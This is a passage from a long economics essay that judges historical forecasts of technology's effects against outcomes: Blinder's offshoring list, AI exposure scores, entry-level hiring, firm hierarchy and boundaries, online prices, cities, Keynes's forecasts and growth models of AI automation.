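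Blinder made the rankings by hand because mechanical methods gave strange results. One researcher's method treated occupations that cluster in a few places as easy to trade over long distances. It ranked judges and lawyers among the easiest workers to replace from abroad and data-entry clerks as nearly impossible to replace. Blinder and Krueger later used surveys and professional coders in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, and again found that about 25% of jobs were offshorable.

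Twelve years after Blinder's forecast, Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared the rankings with job growth in 414 occupations. The occupations ranked most at risk had grown no more slowly than the rest. But people in them were much more likely to work from home, and home working had increased most there. Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do from a distance, but employers mostly let Americans do it from home rather than moving it abroad.

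Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, published Ozimek's study and had an interest in this conclusion. The comparison also can't rule out substantial offshoring, since demand for many of these services was growing and may have hidden the losses. Employment of computer programmers, whom Blinder placed at the top of the list, fell by two-fifths between 2008 and 2018. Even so, using the list to predict which occupations would shrink would have worked no better than chance.

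### What exposure scores measure

AI exposure scores are the modern version of these lists. The best known comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated tasks by whether a language model could at least halve the time they take. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone and counts half if it would need extra software. If an occupation has ten tasks, three of the first kind and four of the second, its exposure is

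(3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 50%.

An occupation with 50% exposure could shrink, grow or stay the same size, because the exposure score leaves out costs and demand. In 1975, tellers would correctly have received a high exposure score for cash machines, but that score would not have been much help to someone deciding whether to become a teller.

Data on what people use AI for come closer to measuring actual change. Anthropic's Economic Index records which tasks people bring to its model Claude, and separates conversations in which the AI does the task from those in which it helps a person do it. These data show where people find AI worth using, but they still don't show how demand will respond.

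BLS's *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) projects that most new jobs over the decade will be in healthcare and social assistance or in professional, scientific and technical services. Much of the work in the first sector is physical. The second includes law, accounting and software, and is among the sectors most exposed to AI. If it loses jobs by 2034, the exposure scores will have been a better guide than the official projection.

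### Young workers

The most detailed evidence so far on exposure and employment comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

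Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%.

Several details fit the task model. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, but not in those where they mostly use it as an assistant. Firms hired fewer young workers rather than laying more of them off, which is the easiest way to shrink a workforce. If 9% of a firm's staff leave each year and it wants 3% fewer people, it can cut hiring by a third and dismiss nobody, so the reduction mostly affects people looking for a first job.

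But exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. They employ more graduates, whose education the pandemic disrupted, and more people who can work from home, which may make beginners harder to train. Interest rates also began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each of these factors.

| Adjustment | Gap in job growth between the most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25 |
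|---|---|
| None | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of graduates | −9 |
| All three | −8, which could be due to chance |

Interest rates seem to explain little, although the measure of sensitivity to them comes from data before 2020 and may fit office work poorly. Education explains much more, but its role is hard to interpret. If AI is best at knowledge people learn from books, it should affect graduates first, so adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. If the pandemic left graduates less prepared, the smaller, adjusted estimate is closer to the truth.

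The number of young workers in the exposed occupations also changed unusually during the pandemic. It rose sharply relative to the least exposed occupations until mid-2020, then fell, and was near its pre-pandemic relative level by November 2022. If the fall had been only a return to normal, it should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years.

The most serious doubt is whether the gap exists outside ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, small enough that it could be due to chance. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services, where the gap is over 20 points in both sources. They differ mainly for education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people had grown faster according to the survey.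 Some of this difference may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, and some young people may have found work at small firms missing from ADP's data.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to ADP's clients, although something other than AI could still have caused the falls.

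In the payroll data, hiring rates have fallen since 2022 across age groups and levels of exposure to AI, even in jobs that AI hardly affects. The slowdown is especially hard on people looking for a first job. Its breadth is a good reason not to attribute the whole decline to AI, but hiring of young people has fallen further in exposed jobs.

AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some American office occupations, though nobody has measured well by how much. Forecasters using exposure scores alone could not have predicted who would lose out, because a 23-year-old and a 45-year-old in the same occupation get the same score even though their tasks often differ. A junior lawyer may summarise documents while a senior one negotiates with clients, so a better forecast would score the two jobs separately. Forecasters would also need to revise it as AI improves, because senior lawyers are protected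 only while clients still want a person to negotiate.

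## Forecasts of how computers would change firms, prices and cities

A forecaster who scores tasks usually assumes firms will keep dividing up work as they do now. But cheaper information can also change who makes a firm's decisions, what it buys from other firms, how much its customers pay and where its staff live. Economists and management scholars forecast that computers would have all of these effects. They all assumed that storing, sending and searching information would become much cheaper. It did, so the outcomes test their reasoning.

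### Middle managers

In 1958, large American companies were installing their first computers and hiring middle managers as fast as they could. That year, in a *Harvard Business Review* article called "Management in the 1980's", Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler forecast that big firms would become more centralised and many middle managers would lose status and pay. They reasoned that computers would reduce much of a middle manager's work to rules, as engineers had earlier done with factory work, and that senior managers could then take back decisions they had delegated.

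Myers, in *The Impact of Computers on Management*, listed their article among predictions that extrapolated the rapid progress of the 1950s into the 1980s. Peter Drucker, a well-known writer on management, reported in *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization* that other experts went further, saying middle management would be gone by 1980 because computers or top managers would make every decision. He thought few predictions had failed so quickly, since a twenty-year boom in middle management began while the forecasts were still in the news. He later reported in *Slimming Management's Midriff* that middle management in many companies had been growing three or four times faster than sales.

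Drucker made much the same mistake in the 1980s, when he predicted that companies would drastically cut managers and layers of management. Dawn's *Rise of the managers* (2016) reports that the number of American managers, supervisors and their support staff instead grew by 90% between 1983 and 2014. Total employment grew by only about 45%.

Some of this growth is just a change of title. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* describes how employers have renamed many supervisors "managers", partly to avoid paying them overtime. Management occupations' share of American employment still rose slightly, from 5.5% in 2002 to 5.8% in 2020, rather than falling as predicted.

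Middle managers' work changed more than their numbers did. The sociologist Letian Zhang found that employers in almost every sector now expect managers to supervise less and collaborate more, according to OOW Section's *New Publication* (2023). So Leavitt and Whisler may have been right that firms would need less routine supervision, but they wrongly assumed that firms would then have little else for middle managers to do.

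Their forecast about the shape of firms was a little more accurate. In *The Flattening Firm*, Rajan and Wulf (2003) studied more than 300 large American companies between 1986 and 1999. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Flattening Corporation*, the number of levels between the chief executive and division heads fell by more than 25%, and the number of division heads reporting directly to the chief executive tripled.

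Because division heads gained authority and pay, Rajan and Wulf saw this as delegation, the opposite of what Leavitt and Whisler expected. But Guadalupe, Li and Wulf's *Who Lives in the C-Suite?* (2012) found that the number of managers reporting to the chief executive had doubled since the mid-1980s, mainly because of functional managers, such as a company-wide head of finance, who usually takes some decisions away from the divisions. Large firms therefore seem to have delegated some decisions and centralised others.

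### Knowing the answer or asking for it

Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) offer an explanation in *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*. Computers make information easier to find, which lets people lower in an organization decide more for themselves, but they also make communication easier, which moves decisions to the people above them. Nurses can now diagnose many complaints that once needed a doctor, because they can look up what they need to know. A century ago, an ambassador could make decisions about war and peace because consulting the government at home was so hard. Easier communication reduced the job to little more than a spokesperson's.

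The reasoning comes from a model in which a worker meets some problems often and others rarely. Let *a* be the monthly cost of knowing how to solve one type of problem, *h* the cost of asking a manager once, and *f* the number of times a month that type comes up. The worker should learn to solve it if

*f* × *h* > *a*.

Suppose a worker meets five types of problem, which come up 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 times a month.

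| | Cost of knowing one type (*a*) | Cost of asking once (*h*) | Types the worker handles alone | Questions to the manager each month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 | $15 | 2 | 8 |
| Cheaper information | $20 | $15 | 4 | 1 |
| Cheaper communication | $100 | $6 | 1 | 18 |
| Both 80% cheaper | $20 | $3 | 2 | 8 |

When information costs less to get, workers make more decisions themselves, and when communication costs less, managers make more of them. If both costs fall in the same proportion, the split between workers and managers stays the same.

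Bloom and colleagues tested this on American and European manufacturers. Plant managers had more autonomy in firms with software that combines data on orders, stock and finances. Production workers had more autonomy in plants with computer-aided design and manufacturing. Both groups had less autonomy in firms with an internal communication network.

Firms that already trust their plant managers might buy different software, so the researchers looked for differences in technology that were unrelated to trust. For example, firms closer to the German headquarters of the leading software supplier were more likely to have its product. The results were stronger when the researchers used such differences. The two effects therefore look real, but a forecaster in 1958 could not have known which cost would fall further. Leavitt and Whisler had considered only how computers would help the people at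 the top.

### Buying instead of making

Computers might also change what a firm does for itself. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find a supplier, agree terms and check the work, and economists call the expense of doing so transaction costs. Malone, Yates and Benjamin (1986), in *Electronic Markets and Electronic Hierarchies*, used this idea to forecast the effect of computers. They reasoned that outside suppliers usually produce more cheaply because they serve many customers, but that buying from them takes more coordination. A firm should therefore buy if

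saving on production > extra cost of coordination.

Malone and colleagues concluded that computers would shift work from firms to markets, except where products were customised and hard to describe. Suppose a firm can make a part for $100 plus $5 of coordination, or buy it for $90 plus $20 of coordination. Making it costs $105 and buying it costs $110, so the firm makes it. If computers halve coordination costs, making it costs $102.50 and buying it costs $100, so the firm buys it instead. Malone (1986), in *A Formal Model of Organizational Structure*, derived such comparisons mathematically and added vulnerability costs, which are an organisation's losses when something goes wrong, such as a supplier failing.

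The forecast depends on coordination costs falling by similar proportions inside and outside the firm. If software cut internal coordination costs by 90% but external ones by only 20%, making the part would cost $100.50 and buying it would cost $106.

Early evidence was consistent with the forecast. Computerised reservation systems had already raised the share of airline bookings made through travel agents from 35% to 70%. In 1994 Malone, Erik Brynjolfsson and others reported that American industries that invested more in information technology had smaller firms two to three years later.

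After that, large firms grew relative to smaller ones. Firms with at least 500 employees employed about 45% of American private-sector workers in 1988 and about 54% in 2019. David Autor and colleagues found that the four largest firms' share of national sales in the average retail industry rose from about 15% in 1982 to 30% in 2012. Software probably helped large firms, because a chain can write one stock-control program and use it in thousands of shops, which lowers its production costs. Malone and colleagues had not expected computers to lower production costs for large firms in particular.

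Firm size is an imperfect test, however, because a company can buy more from suppliers and still grow by selling more. The original forecast was about the share of economic activity that markets coordinate, and nobody measures that well. The forecast may have been right even though the biggest firms grew.

A related forecast about middlemen is easier to check. In the 1995 MIT Sloan Management Review article *Electronic Markets and Virtual Value Chains on the Information Superhighway*, Robert Benjamin, one of Malone's co-authors, and Rolf Wigand calculated that a high-quality shirt would cost almost 62% less without wholesalers and retailers. They suggested that electronic markets might threaten every intermediary between manufacturer and consumer, most likely within ten years. But someone still has to store the shirt, deliver it, vouch for the seller and take it back if it doesn't fit. Many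 shops and travel agents closed, while new intermediaries such as Amazon grew larger than the old ones.

Amazon also complicates the contrast between firms and markets. Independent sellers supply about 60% of the items sold on Amazon, so much of its business is a market, but one firm owns that market and sets the rules.

Malone and colleagues expected the owners of electronic markets to become neutral between sellers. American Airlines had listed its own flights first in its reservation system until rivals and regulators made it stop, and they predicted that the same would happen in other industries. The change has been slow and incomplete online. The European Union fined Google €2.4 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service, and many marketplaces still let sellers pay for a place near the top of the list.

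### Prices online

Prices looked easier to forecast. In search theory, which economists have developed since the early 1960s, a shopper checks another seller if the expected saving is larger than the cost of looking. If a shop charges $20 for a book and there is an even chance that the next one charges $17, the expected saving is $1.50. Few people would cross town for that, but most would click on a link. If everyone compares prices, the more expensive shop loses its customers, so prices should fall and become more uniform.

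Brynjolfsson and Smith (2000), in *Frictionless Commerce?*, gathered over 8,500 prices of books and CDs from 41 online and conventional retailers over 15 months. Online prices were 9 to 16% lower, depending on whether the comparison included tax, delivery and the cost of a shopping trip. The theory correctly predicted that prices would be lower online.

The prediction that online prices would be uniform did worse. Online prices for the same title differed by an average of 33% for books and 25% for CDs. A book is the same wherever people buy it, so differences in the product can't explain the gap. When Brynjolfsson and Smith gave more weight to popular sellers, online prices varied less than prices in shops, because most buyers used a few famous sites.

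Scholten and Smith (2002), in *Price dispersion then and now*, found that prices in 2000, both in shops and online, varied about as much as shop prices had in 1976. Pan, Ratchford and Shankar (2002) noted that some researchers had found more variation online than offline.

Life insurance prices followed the theory more closely. Jeffrey Brown and Austan Goolsbee estimated that comparison websites lowered the price of simple American policies by 8 to 15% in the 1990s. The sites made prices vary more at first, when few people used them, and less as more people did.

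The price advantage of shopping online has since shrunk, at least at large chains. Alberto Cavallo compared online and in-store prices at 56 retailers in ten countries and found in 2017 that they were the same 72% of the time.

Economists had reason to think that easier search might not lower prices even before the internet existed. In 1971 Peter Diamond showed that even tiny search costs can keep prices high. If every shop charges $17 and checking another costs ten cents, one shop can raise its price to $17.05 without losing a customer. The others can then do the same, and so on until all charge the monopoly price. Prices fall only if some shoppers see many prices at once, as they do on the insurance sites.

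Sellers also respond to price comparison. Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison studied a website that ranked computer memory by price, and found that shops advertised a cheap, low-quality product to get to the top of the list and then persuaded customers to upgrade. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues suggest another reason why prices still vary. As people become more productive, their time becomes more valuable, so they give up more when they spend half an hour comparing prices. Easier search can even raise the prices of differentiated products, because buyers who find exactly what they want have less reason to accept a cheaper alternative.

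### Cities and distance

In *The Third Wave* (1980), the futurist Alvin Toffler predicted that millions of people would leave offices and factories to work in an "electronic cottage", a home with a computer linked to their employer. In *The Death of Distance* (1997), the journalist Frances Cairncross argued that the cost of communicating would stop depending on distance, which would let companies put many kinds of work almost anywhere. Calls did become nearly free, as she expected. Many people concluded that cities would decline, since they are an expensive way to keep people close together.

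Gaspar and Glaeser (1996), in *Information Technology and the Future of Cities*, pointed out that a phone call can replace a meeting, but it can also start or maintain a relationship that leads to more meetings. Suppose someone meets each of 20 business contacts five times a year, for a total of 100 meetings, and email then replaces two of the five meetings with each contact. If the person still has 20 contacts, meetings fall to 60, but if email makes it easy to keep up with 40, they rise to 120.

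Their data suggested that telecommunications complemented face-to-face meetings, or at least were not a strong substitute for them. In their model of learning, conversation works better than written material when ideas are complicated. The Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* reported that email was most common in the largest cities, even among people with the same level of education. This is weak evidence, since people in big cities may adopt any new technology early.

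*The Effect of Information and Communication Technologies on Urban Structure* (2007), by contrast, found that as countries gained telephone lines, their cities became more similar in size and economic activity became more spread out. The evidence for the internet was weaker but pointed the same way.

Both arguments can be right, but about different kinds of work. *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?* (Glaeser and Ponzetto) describes how better communication let corporate leaders stay in older cities while they managed factories in cheaper places. Of the 20 American cities with more than 450,000 people in 1950, 17 lost population over the next 30 years, and those that depended mainly on manufacturing did worst. New York grew from 7.1 million people in 1980 to 8.8 million in 2020, while Detroit shrank from 1.2 million to 640,000. *Demand for Density?* (Glaeser 2000) still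 treated whether cities were becoming obsolete as an open question, and New York clearly did not become obsolete over the next 20 years.

Then the pandemic produced much of what Toffler had imagined. In surveys by José María Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis, Americans worked from home on about 7% of paid days in 2019, over 60% in the spring of 2020 and a little over a quarter since 2023. Video calls had been cheap for years, but the pandemic forced firms to try home working at the same time, and many found that it suited them better than they had expected.

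Even this did not disperse people across the country. Arjun Ramani and Bloom found that households and businesses moved from the centres of large American cities to their suburbs, but few moved from large cities to small ones. Someone who goes to the office twice a week can accept a longer commute but still has to live within reach. By 2024 about a fifth of American office space was empty. Toffler's forecast about offices therefore came partly true four decades later, but big cities have so far not emptied as others expected.

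### Attention and superstars

Some of the best early forecasts came from simple theory. In 1971 Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". A computer that only produces more reports therefore doesn't help a busy manager, who needs one that takes in more information than it gives out.

Information is useless unless someone attends to it, so the elasticity of substitution between information and attention is low. When information becomes nearly free but people's time is still limited, attention becomes the valuable input, as the scarcer of any two inputs that people need together would. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about three-quarters of its 2024 revenue from advertising, mostly by helping people find things and selling some of their attention.

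Simon's argument predicts the direction of change but not which firms would gain from it. American newspapers also sold their readers' attention to advertisers, but their advertising revenue fell from about $49 billion in 2006 to under $10 billion in 2020.

In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), Sherwin Rosen explained why a small advantage in talent can bring an enormous income. He assumed that buyers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and that technology lets a performer serve a larger audience at little extra cost. Two almost equally good singers earn the same if each fills a 1,000-seat hall. But if a million people can buy a recording and most choose the slightly better singer, that singer may earn ten times as much as the other.

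The spread of television provided a good test because different parts of the United States got stations at different times. Felix Koenig found that when a local station opened, the best-paid entertainers in the area earned much more and those below star level did worse. Later data also fit the theory. The economist Alan Krueger reported that the top 1% of performers took 26% of concert revenue in 1982 and 56% in 2003.

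Another sound argument seemed to predict the opposite. In 2004 Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, argued that demand would move from hits towards a "long tail" of works that each appeal to only a few people, because online shops have no shelf space to ration and so can sell them. He was right that such works would find buyers. Brynjolfsson, Smith and Yu Hu estimated that titles too obscure for a typical large bookshop made up over a third of Amazon's book sales in 2008. But stars can gain at the same time, mostly at the expense of performers in the middle. To predict the net effect on a market, a forecaster needs to know how much buyers' tastes differ.

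### AI agents inside firms

Simon and Rosen reasoned about things that computers could not multiply, such as a reader's time or a star's talent, and correctly predicted the direction of change. Leavitt and Whisler, and the people who expected cities to decline, compared two ways of doing things but overlooked that computers would improve both. People forecasting the effects of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, can make the same mistake.

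Some forecasters expect AI to make companies flatter, but in the model that Bloom and colleagues used, the result depends on which of two effects is larger. Workers can get answers from a program without years of training, which should move decisions down and reduce the need for managers. But AI can also summarise thousands of reports for headquarters, which makes it easier to refer decisions upwards.

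The research firm Gartner forecast that by 2026 one in five companies would use AI to eliminate over half of their middle-management roles (reported in Slack-Jorgensen, 2025, *Middle Management is Being Rewritten, Not Removed*). The forecast is precise enough to score in principle, but companies define middle management differently and often have several reasons for cutting it. *What's the Future of Middle Management?* (Gavett and Sawhney, 2025) notes that middle managers' share of the American workforce had so far risen. But Gartner's data show managers overseeing nearly three times as many people as in 2017, according to *Big companies shrink manager, executive ranks* (Becker's Hospital Review). These figures are hard to reconcile unless many people with the title of manager have no one reporting to them.

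*Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) has better data on the number of layers in firms. It uses online CVs to work out which jobs lead to which in more than 3,100 American public companies. The average company had about ten layers, and hierarchies became flatter between 2016 and 2023. Companies that advertised more jobs requiring AI skills tended to lose layers.

That fits the prediction for knowledge becoming easier to acquire, but it is only suggestive. The result is significant only at the 10% level, so it could fairly easily be due to chance, and it comes mostly from years before AI agents were in wide use. Ewens and Giroud also found that drug companies added about 4% more layers after the pandemic raised demand for their products. A company that grows because of AI might therefore add layers to handle higher demand, even as easier access to knowledge leads it to remove some.

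### AI agents as buyers and sellers

Malone and colleagues imagined in 1986 that travellers would have "automated buyers' agents" to weigh fares against arrival times and window seats. Such agents now exist, and Shahidi and colleagues expect them to shift the boundary between what firms make and what they buy, because software may soon search, negotiate and check contracts at very low cost. This repeats the 1986 argument and leaves the same gap, since a firm can also use the agents to coordinate its own departments. The agents may help markets more, because markets start with higher coordination costs, but that isn't enough to predict whether large firms will shrink.

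The forecast that prices would become more uniform is now stronger. People stop comparing prices because their time is valuable and they get bored, but a program can check 500 sellers overnight for a few cents. It can also start negotiating for a holiday rental 18 months ahead. An agent that works for the buyer should ignore much of the advertising and notice an expensive add-on, which would make the memory shops' trick less profitable.

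Much depends on whether users bring their own agent to every site or a platform lends one to its visitors, a distinction drawn by Shahidi and colleagues. A shop's agent may know the stock better, but the shop can program it to favour its own products and not to mention a rival's. The history of airline bookings and online search suggests that platforms will do this where they can. Sellers may also use what agents reveal about buyers to charge each of them a different price, so uniform prices are likely mainly where goods are standard and agents are independent.

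AI agents will probably take over simple choices first. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, which is easy to explain to a program. A buyer's preferences are harder to explain because they may include light, noise, schools, the commute and many other things, some of which become clear only on a visit.

Simon's argument about attention gives the firmest forecast. Suppose 100 people each apply for five jobs, and employers receive 500 applications. If AI agents let each person apply for 50, employers receive 5,000 for the same number of jobs. Each applicant gains by sending more, but together they make it harder for employers to find the right person. Shahidi and colleagues cite research on this kind of congestion and expect platforms to respond with fees, limits or proof that a human is involved. Employers can also use AI to read applications, which relieves the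 shortage of attention but makes a well-written letter a weaker sign of real interest.

Superstar theory is harder to apply to the firms that sell agents. Developers can copy a good agent at almost no cost, so the best one could win nearly the whole market. But if several are almost equally good and buyers don't mind which they use, competition will push the price down to the cost of computing. Shahidi and colleagues therefore think agents will have less pricing power than human brokers, unless quality depends on how much computing an agent uses. In that case, a company might pay far more for an agent to negotiate a merger than to book a flight.

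## Forecasts of long-run growth and how people use higher incomes

Economists have also forecast how rich whole countries would become and what people would do with the extra income. Sometimes they got only one of the two right.

### Keynes and the 15-hour week

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes (1930) predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high within 100 years. He also suggested that people could share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week.

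A fourfold rise in a century requires growth of 1.4% a year, and an eightfold rise requires 2.1%. Keynes gave no formula, but he thought technical efficiency was rising by more than 1% a year and worked out what would happen if capital grew by 2% a year. In the textbook production function, with constant labour and a weight of one third on capital, those rates multiply output by about 5.2 in a century.

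Keynes's income forecast has done well. With four years left until 2030, British output per person is more than four times its 1930 level, and American output per person is about seven times its 1930 level. British output per person had roughly tripled in the century before 1930, so his forecast has also been more accurate than one that assumed the earlier trend would continue.

Averaged over the whole year, including holidays, British workers worked about 43 hours a week around 1930 and work about 29 today. Keynes's forecast of 15 hours is 14 too low. A forecast of no change would have been 14 too high, so Keynes's was no more accurate. Hours had been falling slowly since the 1870s, and a forecast that the slow decline would continue would have been more accurate than either.

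Higher pay affects hours in two ways. People can afford more time off, but each hour off costs them more in lost wages. A simple model combines the two effects in one number, η:

new hours = old hours × (new hourly pay ÷ old hourly pay)^(−η).

British output per hour has risen about sixfold since 1930. If pay rose equally fast, the fall in weekly hours from 43 to 29 implies that η, the percentage fall in hours for each 1% rise in pay, was about 0.2. A fall to 15 hours would have required an η of about 0.6. The fall in hours between 1870 and 1930 implied an η of roughly 0.3, so a forecaster who used that estimate would have come much closer to the actual 29 hours.

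Keynes's forecasts were also hard to reconcile with each other. If people cut their working week from 43 hours to 15, the growth rates above would raise output to only 2.6 times its starting level, because people would take much of the gain as free time.

Keynes reasoned that people have absolute needs, which they could soon satisfy, and relative needs, which come from wanting to be better off than others and may have no limit. He expected absolute needs to matter more. But inventors kept creating things, such as air travel and new medicines, that people wanted whether or not their neighbours had them.

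Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, mainly blames inequality, because the typical family's income has risen much less than average output. This helps explain American working hours since the 1970s, but it is less helpful for the 25 years after the Second World War, when the standard American working week stayed at about 40 hours even though typical incomes rose quickly.

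Keynes said the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, might be solved within a century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population. The Second World War broke out nine years later, and world population has since quadrupled, so this claim can't be judged right or wrong. The unmet conditions do little to excuse his forecast of working hours, because incomes rose about as much as he expected anyway.

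### The Paley Commission's totals

In 1952 a commission appointed by President Truman and led by the broadcasting executive William Paley forecast America's need for materials in 1975. Hans Landsberg, an economist who later made similar forecasts, compared the commission's figures with the outcomes.

| | 1950 | Forecast for 1975 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 151 million | 193 million | 216 million |
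| Labour force | 63 million | 82 million | 95 million |
| Working week | – | 15% shorter | 10% shorter |
| Growth in output per hour | – | 2.5% a year | 3% a year |
| Growth in total output | – | 3.0% a year | 3.3% a year |

The commission did not foresee the long baby boom or the rise in women's employment. The share of American women in the labour force rose from about 34% in 1950 to 46% in 1975, which added roughly ten million workers. The commission could forecast materials without considering who would look after children, but it could not forecast the number of workers that way.

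All four errors in the parts of the forecast were towards too little output, so they could not have cancelled out to make the forecast of total output look accurate. Multiplying the actual changes in the labour force, hours and output per hour gives growth of about 4.3% a year, not 3.3%. Higher unemployment in 1975 explains some of the difference, and the measure of output per hour may cover only part of the economy. Growth was about 3.7% a year according to current official figures, so the economy grew to about 2.5 times its 1950 size, whereas the commission had expected it to double. The forecast was also no better than the baseline, because 3% was the average growth rate of the previous century.

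Errors did cancel out in the energy forecast. The commission expected total energy use to grow by 3% a year, with industry growing faster, transport more slowly, and homes and businesses at about that rate. Industry's use actually grew by 2.4%, transport's by 3.1%, and that of homes and businesses by 4.1%, while the total grew by 3.1%. The forecast would have been useful for planning the nation's fuel supply, but it would have led a seller of air conditioners to expect far too little growth.

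The commission's record on individual materials was similar. It correctly expected demand for aluminium to grow much faster than demand for copper or lead. It expected demand for magnesium to grow at least eighteenfold, but demand grew only about fivefold, partly because car makers did not adopt magnesium engine blocks.

### Simon and Heilbroner on family income

Herbert Simon forecast in a book that average family income would reach $28,000 soon after 2000. In a review of the book, the economist Robert Heilbroner extended the forecast at 3% a year to $56,000 by 2025 and $224,000 a century after the review, all in 1966 dollars. According to A Technology Job Is No Excuse, Heilbroner thought demand would reach a ceiling long before then, unless the economy became "a collective vomitorium". Simon replied that people with a little warning could find reasonable ways to spend the money "without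 vomiting".

Average family income was about $66,000 in 2000 according to census figures, or about $12,400 in 1966 dollars, which is less than half of Simon's figure of $28,000. Growth of 3% a year would have raised the 1966 average of about $8,400 to $28,000 in about 40 years, but average income grew by only about 1.2% a year up to 2000. A difference of 1.8 percentage points a year is enough to halve the result over 40 years. Productivity growth slowed after 1973, families became smaller, and employers paid more of their staff's compensation as health insurance, which the census measure leaves out.

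Simon was wrong about income but right about how people would spend it. By 2000, the richest fifth of families had an average income of roughly $29,000 in 1966 dollars, which makes them a fair test of Heilbroner's ceiling. They saved more of their income than other families, but they also bought larger houses, more travel and more education. Keynes had forecast income correctly but misjudged what people would do with it.

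Some economists think their profession is usually too pessimistic about growth. Econlib (2006) quotes the economic historian Robert Fogel as saying that forecasts made at the end of the Second World War were all too pessimistic. Fogel recalled Kuznets, a pioneer of national accounts, saying that economists in 1850 and around 1900 had thought recent progress was too great to continue. The Paley Commission's forecasts fit this pattern, but Simon's don't. The pessimists of the 1940s had just lived through the Depression, while Simon was writing during a boom, so forecasters may rely too much on recent experience.

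### Growth when machines can replace labour

Keynes and Simon both assumed that growth would continue at an ordinary rate. Economic theory gives a different forecast if AI can do the work of producing goods and of finding new ideas. Three equations are enough to see why. The first is the production function from earlier, in which *A* stands for the stock of useful ideas:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^α × *L*^(1−α).

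The second says that capital grows when people invest more than wears out. If they invest a fraction *s* of output, and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year,

change in *K* = *s* × *Y* − δ × *K*.

The third describes research, which also uses machines and people:

change in *A* = *c* × *A*^φ × *K*^β × *L*^(1−β).

Here *c* is a constant, β is the weight on machines in research, and φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If φ is 1, a given research effort always raises *A* by the same percentage, but if φ is lower, that percentage shrinks as *A* grows.

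Suppose the number of human workers stays constant. Capital grows faster and faster only if output per unit of capital keeps rising, which requires

growth of *A* > (1 − α) × growth of *K*.

Ideas grow faster and faster only if additional machines more than make up for the increasing difficulty of research:

β × growth of *K* > (1 − φ) × growth of *A*.

Both can be true at once only if

β > (1 − α) × (1 − φ).

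When this condition holds, more machines produce more ideas, those ideas raise output, and people invest part of that output in more machines. The amount they invest affects how soon growth speeds up, but not whether the condition holds. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) derive a slightly more general version of the condition in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*.

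The hardest number to choose is φ. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that American research effort had grown more than twentyfold since the 1930s without raising the growth rate. These results imply that φ is about −2 for the whole economy, which is the value used in the table. The table also treats automation as a rise in the weights on machines.

| What machines can do | α | β | (1 − α) × (1 − φ) | Does growth keep accelerating? |
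|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly what they do today | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.0 | No |
| All research, but no more production | 0.33 | 1 | 2.0 | No |
| 70% of both | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | No |
| 80% of both | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Yes |
| All of both | 1 | 1 | 0 | Yes |

With these numbers, growth accelerates without limit once machines' weight exceeds 75% in both production and research. If φ were 0, the threshold would be 50%, and automating all research would be enough by itself. The direction of the forecast is therefore much more certain than the threshold.

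In some versions of the model, output becomes infinite on a particular date. That can't happen because energy, land and materials are limited, so these versions must stop being accurate before then. They could still be right about an earlier period of very fast growth.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) consider whether AI could make the economy grow about ten times as fast as it does today. Like Hanson, they argue that an AI workforce could expand much faster than a human population. For example, if labour has a weight of 0.6 and new chips increase the effective workforce by 50% a year, this alone would raise output by about 28% a year. They examine nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and conclude that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, though they say nobody should be highly confident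 of it.

### Tasks that stay slow

The model above assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between machines and labour. If tasks are poor substitutes, those that machines can't speed up limit how much the others can add to output, as in the earlier calculation about an input that becomes free.

Suppose half of an economy's costs go to tasks in which productivity rises by 30% a year, and half to tasks in which it rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth starts fast but slows as the faster-improving tasks become cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their money on them.

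| Years from the start | Fast-improving tasks' share of costs | Growth in output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15.5% a year |
| 10 | 19% | 6.5% |
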